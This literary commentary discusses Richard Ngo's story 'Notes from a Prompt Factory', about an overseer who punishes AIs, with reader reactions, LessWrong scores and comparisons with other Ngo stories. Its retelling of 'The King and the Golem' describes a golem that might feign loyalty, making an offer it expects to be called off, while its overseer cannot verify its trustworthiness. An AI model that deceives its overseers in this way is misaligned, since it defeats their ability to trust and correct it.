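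One reader regretted reading the story. They found it "shockingly unpleasant" and didn't know why it had affected them so strongly, as they weren't especially tender-minded. But in the same comment they praised its literary quality, called it a contribution to the philosophical discussion of AI, and said it certainly deserved a place on the site. They asked only for a content warning. Ngo apologised and added one above the first line. It warns of severe suffering that is "not described in detail" but that several people had found unpleasant or horrifying.

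The note is accurate, because Ngo never describes the punishment. It probably upset people because it lasts so long and 457 did so little to deserve it. Much of the story is close to office comedy, with a vain man losing arguments over lunch. Near the end, the reader learns that 457 is still on the wall months later. A warning at the top reduces that shock, which is presumably what the reader who asked for one wanted.

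The story reminded jmh of *The Rebel*, a Korean historical drama, because both seemed to be about the mistaken belief that violence and fear keep a society in order. Someone replied that jmh surely understood this belief, since states also use force against people who defy their laws. jmh answered that some punishment is necessary, and that the flawed idea is that if beating people a little doesn't work, you should beat them more.

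That describes how the narrator treats 252, but not how he treats 457, which broke no rule and immediately got an unlimited sentence. The comparison with a state fits his more moderate colleagues better.

Another commenter said of the narrator's opening boast that extreme assholes often claim that everyone is like them and that they alone admit it. Someone agreed, replying that people use this line to command respect for bad behaviour. Other readers argued over why the narrator punishes and whether he is a copied mind himself.

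The words "Notes From a Prompt Factory" also appear in a separate LessWrong discussion, in a comment that doesn't discuss Ngo's story. The commenter was describing the limits of getting useful work out of a language model trained only to predict internet text by prompting alone, and used the words as an example of an opening that such a model would continue as fiction, because fiction follows such titles online.

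### Scores and the 2024 review

On 6 April 2025 the story had 19 comments and a score of 103 points from readers' upvotes and downvotes, according to *Fiction*, a page that collects the stories on LessWrong. It tied for eleventh among the 24 stories by Ngo listed there. "The ants and the grasshopper", a fable from June 2023, was far ahead of the rest with 461 points.

The story's number of comments is more unusual than its score. Six other stories by Ngo had between 97 and 113 points, but none had more than ten comments. "The Witching Hour" had 113 points and one comment. Readers evidently had more to say about the overseer than about most of Ngo's characters, although some of the comments were about social networks.

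LessWrong also holds an annual review, in which users nominate, discuss and vote on older posts to identify those that have held up best. Posts from 2024 became eligible at the end of 2025. Users nominated 671 of them, and 196 received at least one written review and a positive vote total. The site permanently displays the top 50. It isn't clear whether Ngo's story was nominated. Some of his 2023 fiction received reviews, including four for "The ants and the grasshopper" and one for "The King and the Golem".

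### Three other stories

Ngo sorts his fiction into three groups in *Stories*. The traditional short stories are mostly about the human side of the future, and he recommends starting with "The Witness". The vignettes and fables explore an idea more directly. The third group, which he calls "AI autofiction", describes how the world might look to future AIs and usually assumes more technical knowledge.

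Ngo lists "Notes from a Prompt Factory" without saying which group it belongs to. By his definitions it is a traditional short story, since it is about an office worker and his colleagues and requires no technical knowledge to follow. Readers who think the narrator is a machine could call it AI autofiction, but it would be an odd example because the narrator's life looks so ordinary and human.

The table compares it with three better-known stories, using the scores that LessWrong showed on 6 April 2025.

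| Story | Who tells it | Posted | Points | Comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Notes from a Prompt Factory" | The overseer | March 2024 | 103 | 19 |
| "The King and the Golem" | An outside narrator | September 2023 | 190 | 19 |
| "Succession" | A space probe | December 2023 | 159 | 48 |
| "The Gentle Romance" | An outside narrator | January 2025 | 231 | 46 |

"The King and the Golem" is a fable about a king who has everything except someone he can trust. He offers a reward for the most trustworthy thing in the kingdom, but finds a flaw in everything his subjects bring him. So he has his craftsmen build a golem, an artificial servant that runs on written instructions. It makes mistakes at first, and the king's people correct them until they can find no more. The king tempts it with freedom, fame and fortune, but it refuses them all.

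Eventually the king realises that the golem has become wiser than he is, and that he could no longer tell if it were plotting against him. The golem offers to stand inside a burning building if he orders it to. But the king would hate to lose it, and he sees that a disloyal golem might make the same offer, expecting him to call off the test at the last minute. He can't check the instructions in its head either, because many people wrote them over many years. The story ends at dusk with the two facing each other, the king holding his crown.

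The fable won the $1,500 first prize in the AI Fables Writing Contest, which drew between 33 and 40 submissions. The judges liked how it showed the difficulty of verifying trustworthiness and hinted at the downsides of trusting nothing. The YouTube channel Rational Animations later made a film of it.

The king and the overseer have opposite problems. The king can't tell what is behind the golem's blank face, while the overseer's AIs have expressive faces and he understands 457's sympathy at once. The overseer suspects one AI of subversion but never worries that his AIs might outwit him, and the king never asks whether the golem would mind burning.

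One episode in the fable bears directly on the punishment wall. A mother presents her daughter as the most trustworthy thing in the kingdom, but admits that she disciplines the girl firmly. The king forbids anyone to discipline her for a month, after which she is as wild as any child in the palace, showing that her good behaviour had depended on the discipline. Unlike the king, the overseer has never tried going without punishment.

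Slavery also came up in the discussion of the fable, where one commenter argued that people demand things of AIs that no human would accept, since humans hide their thoughts, lie, and fight back when threatened or enslaved. A reply pointed out that we hold very powerful institutions, such as courts and governments, to high standards, and asked whether AIs belong with them. The golem probably does, because it helps enforce the king's laws and could overthrow him. 457 has no power over anyone, so this reason for strictness doesn't apply to it.

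"The Gentle Romance" is closer to the overseer's story and is nearly its reverse, though Ngo hasn't said he intended this. It follows an unnamed man who lives alone and doesn't socialise much. He buys augmented-reality glasses but leaves their AI assistant off for months because he shudders at the thought of an AI watching and judging him. When he gives in and turns it on, he finds it easier to talk to than people.

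Over the following years he uses AI to learn how to be with people. He joins a book club, makes friends and marries Elena. The couple give up their bodies to live as software, merge into one mind, have three virtual children, and join a group mind with their friends. Near the end he is briefly alone in his head again, and he thinks back with love to the cynical young man he used to be.

The man in "The Gentle Romance" does what 457 advised the overseer to do. He makes friends and confides in his AIs, and it works. He also starts out with some of the overseer's resentment. A brain scanner shows him that he has been suppressing anger about how hard he must work before anyone will compliment or even acknowledge him.

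Both men also recognise themselves in a machine. One of the AI services in "The Gentle Romance" imitates the man's future self, and it jars him by calling him an idiot, as he often calls himself. For a few days he deliberately records only calm, gentle messages for it to learn from. Its voice becomes kinder, and he finds it easier to be kind to himself. The overseer notices his own expression on his AIs' faces and does nothing about it.

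"The Gentle Romance" deals less with what people owe to AIs. The assistant describes its own mind as alien, and the man never asks whether it wants anything. He does worry that the partial copies of his own mind, which he keeps starting and shutting down, might be afraid. He has a device implanted in his brain, partly so that their memories can survive. His concern seems to begin with minds made from his own, whereas the overseer glimpses himself in 457 just before sending it to the wall.

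An AI narrates "Succession". *The Gentle Romance Book Review*, which covers the later collection, says the narrator is a von Neumann probe colonising a distant galaxy. A von Neumann probe is a spacecraft that can build copies of itself from materials it finds. The reviewer particularly enjoyed the realistic engineering, with numbers that add up.

Ngo puts much less effort into the machinery of the prompt factory. The reader knows the AI, 457, only through the man tormenting it, who summarises its long, earnest speech in a few sentences and never reports what it says on the punishment wall. A version told by 457 would be AI autofiction, and probably much harder to read.

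### The collection

In December 2025 Encour Press published *The Gentle Romance: Stories of AI and Humanity*, Ngo's first collection. Most of its 22 stories are revised versions of ones he had posted online. Three are new: "Lentando," about the consultant Liza; "The Biggest Short," about two traders who buy and sell reputations; and "Kuhn's Ladder," set in a simulated utopia with inexplicable glitches.

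"Notes from a Prompt Factory" is very probably in the book, because two reviewers seem to describe it. The Goodreads reader who noticed the Underground Man reference went back to read the passage carefully and found it "BITINGLY good", and terrifying to anyone who lets their imagination run. Barker mentions a story about a worker who abuses his AI agents. Neither reviewer gives the story's title or compares the printed text with the online version, so Ngo may have changed the title or the text.

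The collection has had a warm reception from a small number of readers. Of 24 ratings on Goodreads, 15 were five stars and two were below three. Four of the eight written reviews there came from people who had received free copies. One reader, Gavin, predicted that the title would badly mislead a lot of people. Readers who expect a romance will probably find it misleading when they reach the punishment wall.

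In the publisher's description, the novelist Hannu Rajaniemi writes that "even at his cruelest, Ngo is kind". That is hard to apply to "Notes from a Prompt Factory", unless the kindness is in Ngo's portrayal of 457, whose only fault is being considerate to the wrong man. *The Gentle Romance Book Review* likens Ngo to Arthur C. Clarke, and says that he is mostly concerned with realistic possibilities and doesn't use much humour. "Notes from a Prompt Factory" is an exception on both counts, because its office is barely plausible as engineering and much of the story is funny, including the pun about artificial senescence and the complaint about Simon's chin.

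Readers of the book and LessWrong readers didn't always like the same stories. The same review found "Trojan Sky" alien and slow, although it had reached 218 points on LessWrong within a month. A Goodreads reader, Meghan, said the parable style of "The King and the Golem" sometimes pulled her out of the story.

Barker had the most trouble with the book and gave up about three quarters of the way through. He complains that Ngo tells readers as little as possible and leaves them to work out the details, and he says the tale of the abusive worker may be the only one he understood. He had bought the book after Kevin Kelly, a co-founder of *Wired*, recommended it in a newsletter. In Recomendo's *Rewarding sci-fi book*, Kelly writes that he found more insights per page in it than in any book he had read for a long while.

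"Notes from a Prompt Factory" is easy to follow. It takes place in an office with a cafeteria and a leaderboard, and halfway through, the narrator stops to explain what is on each of his walls. Barker could follow it, but he wasn't sure that it had a larger point.
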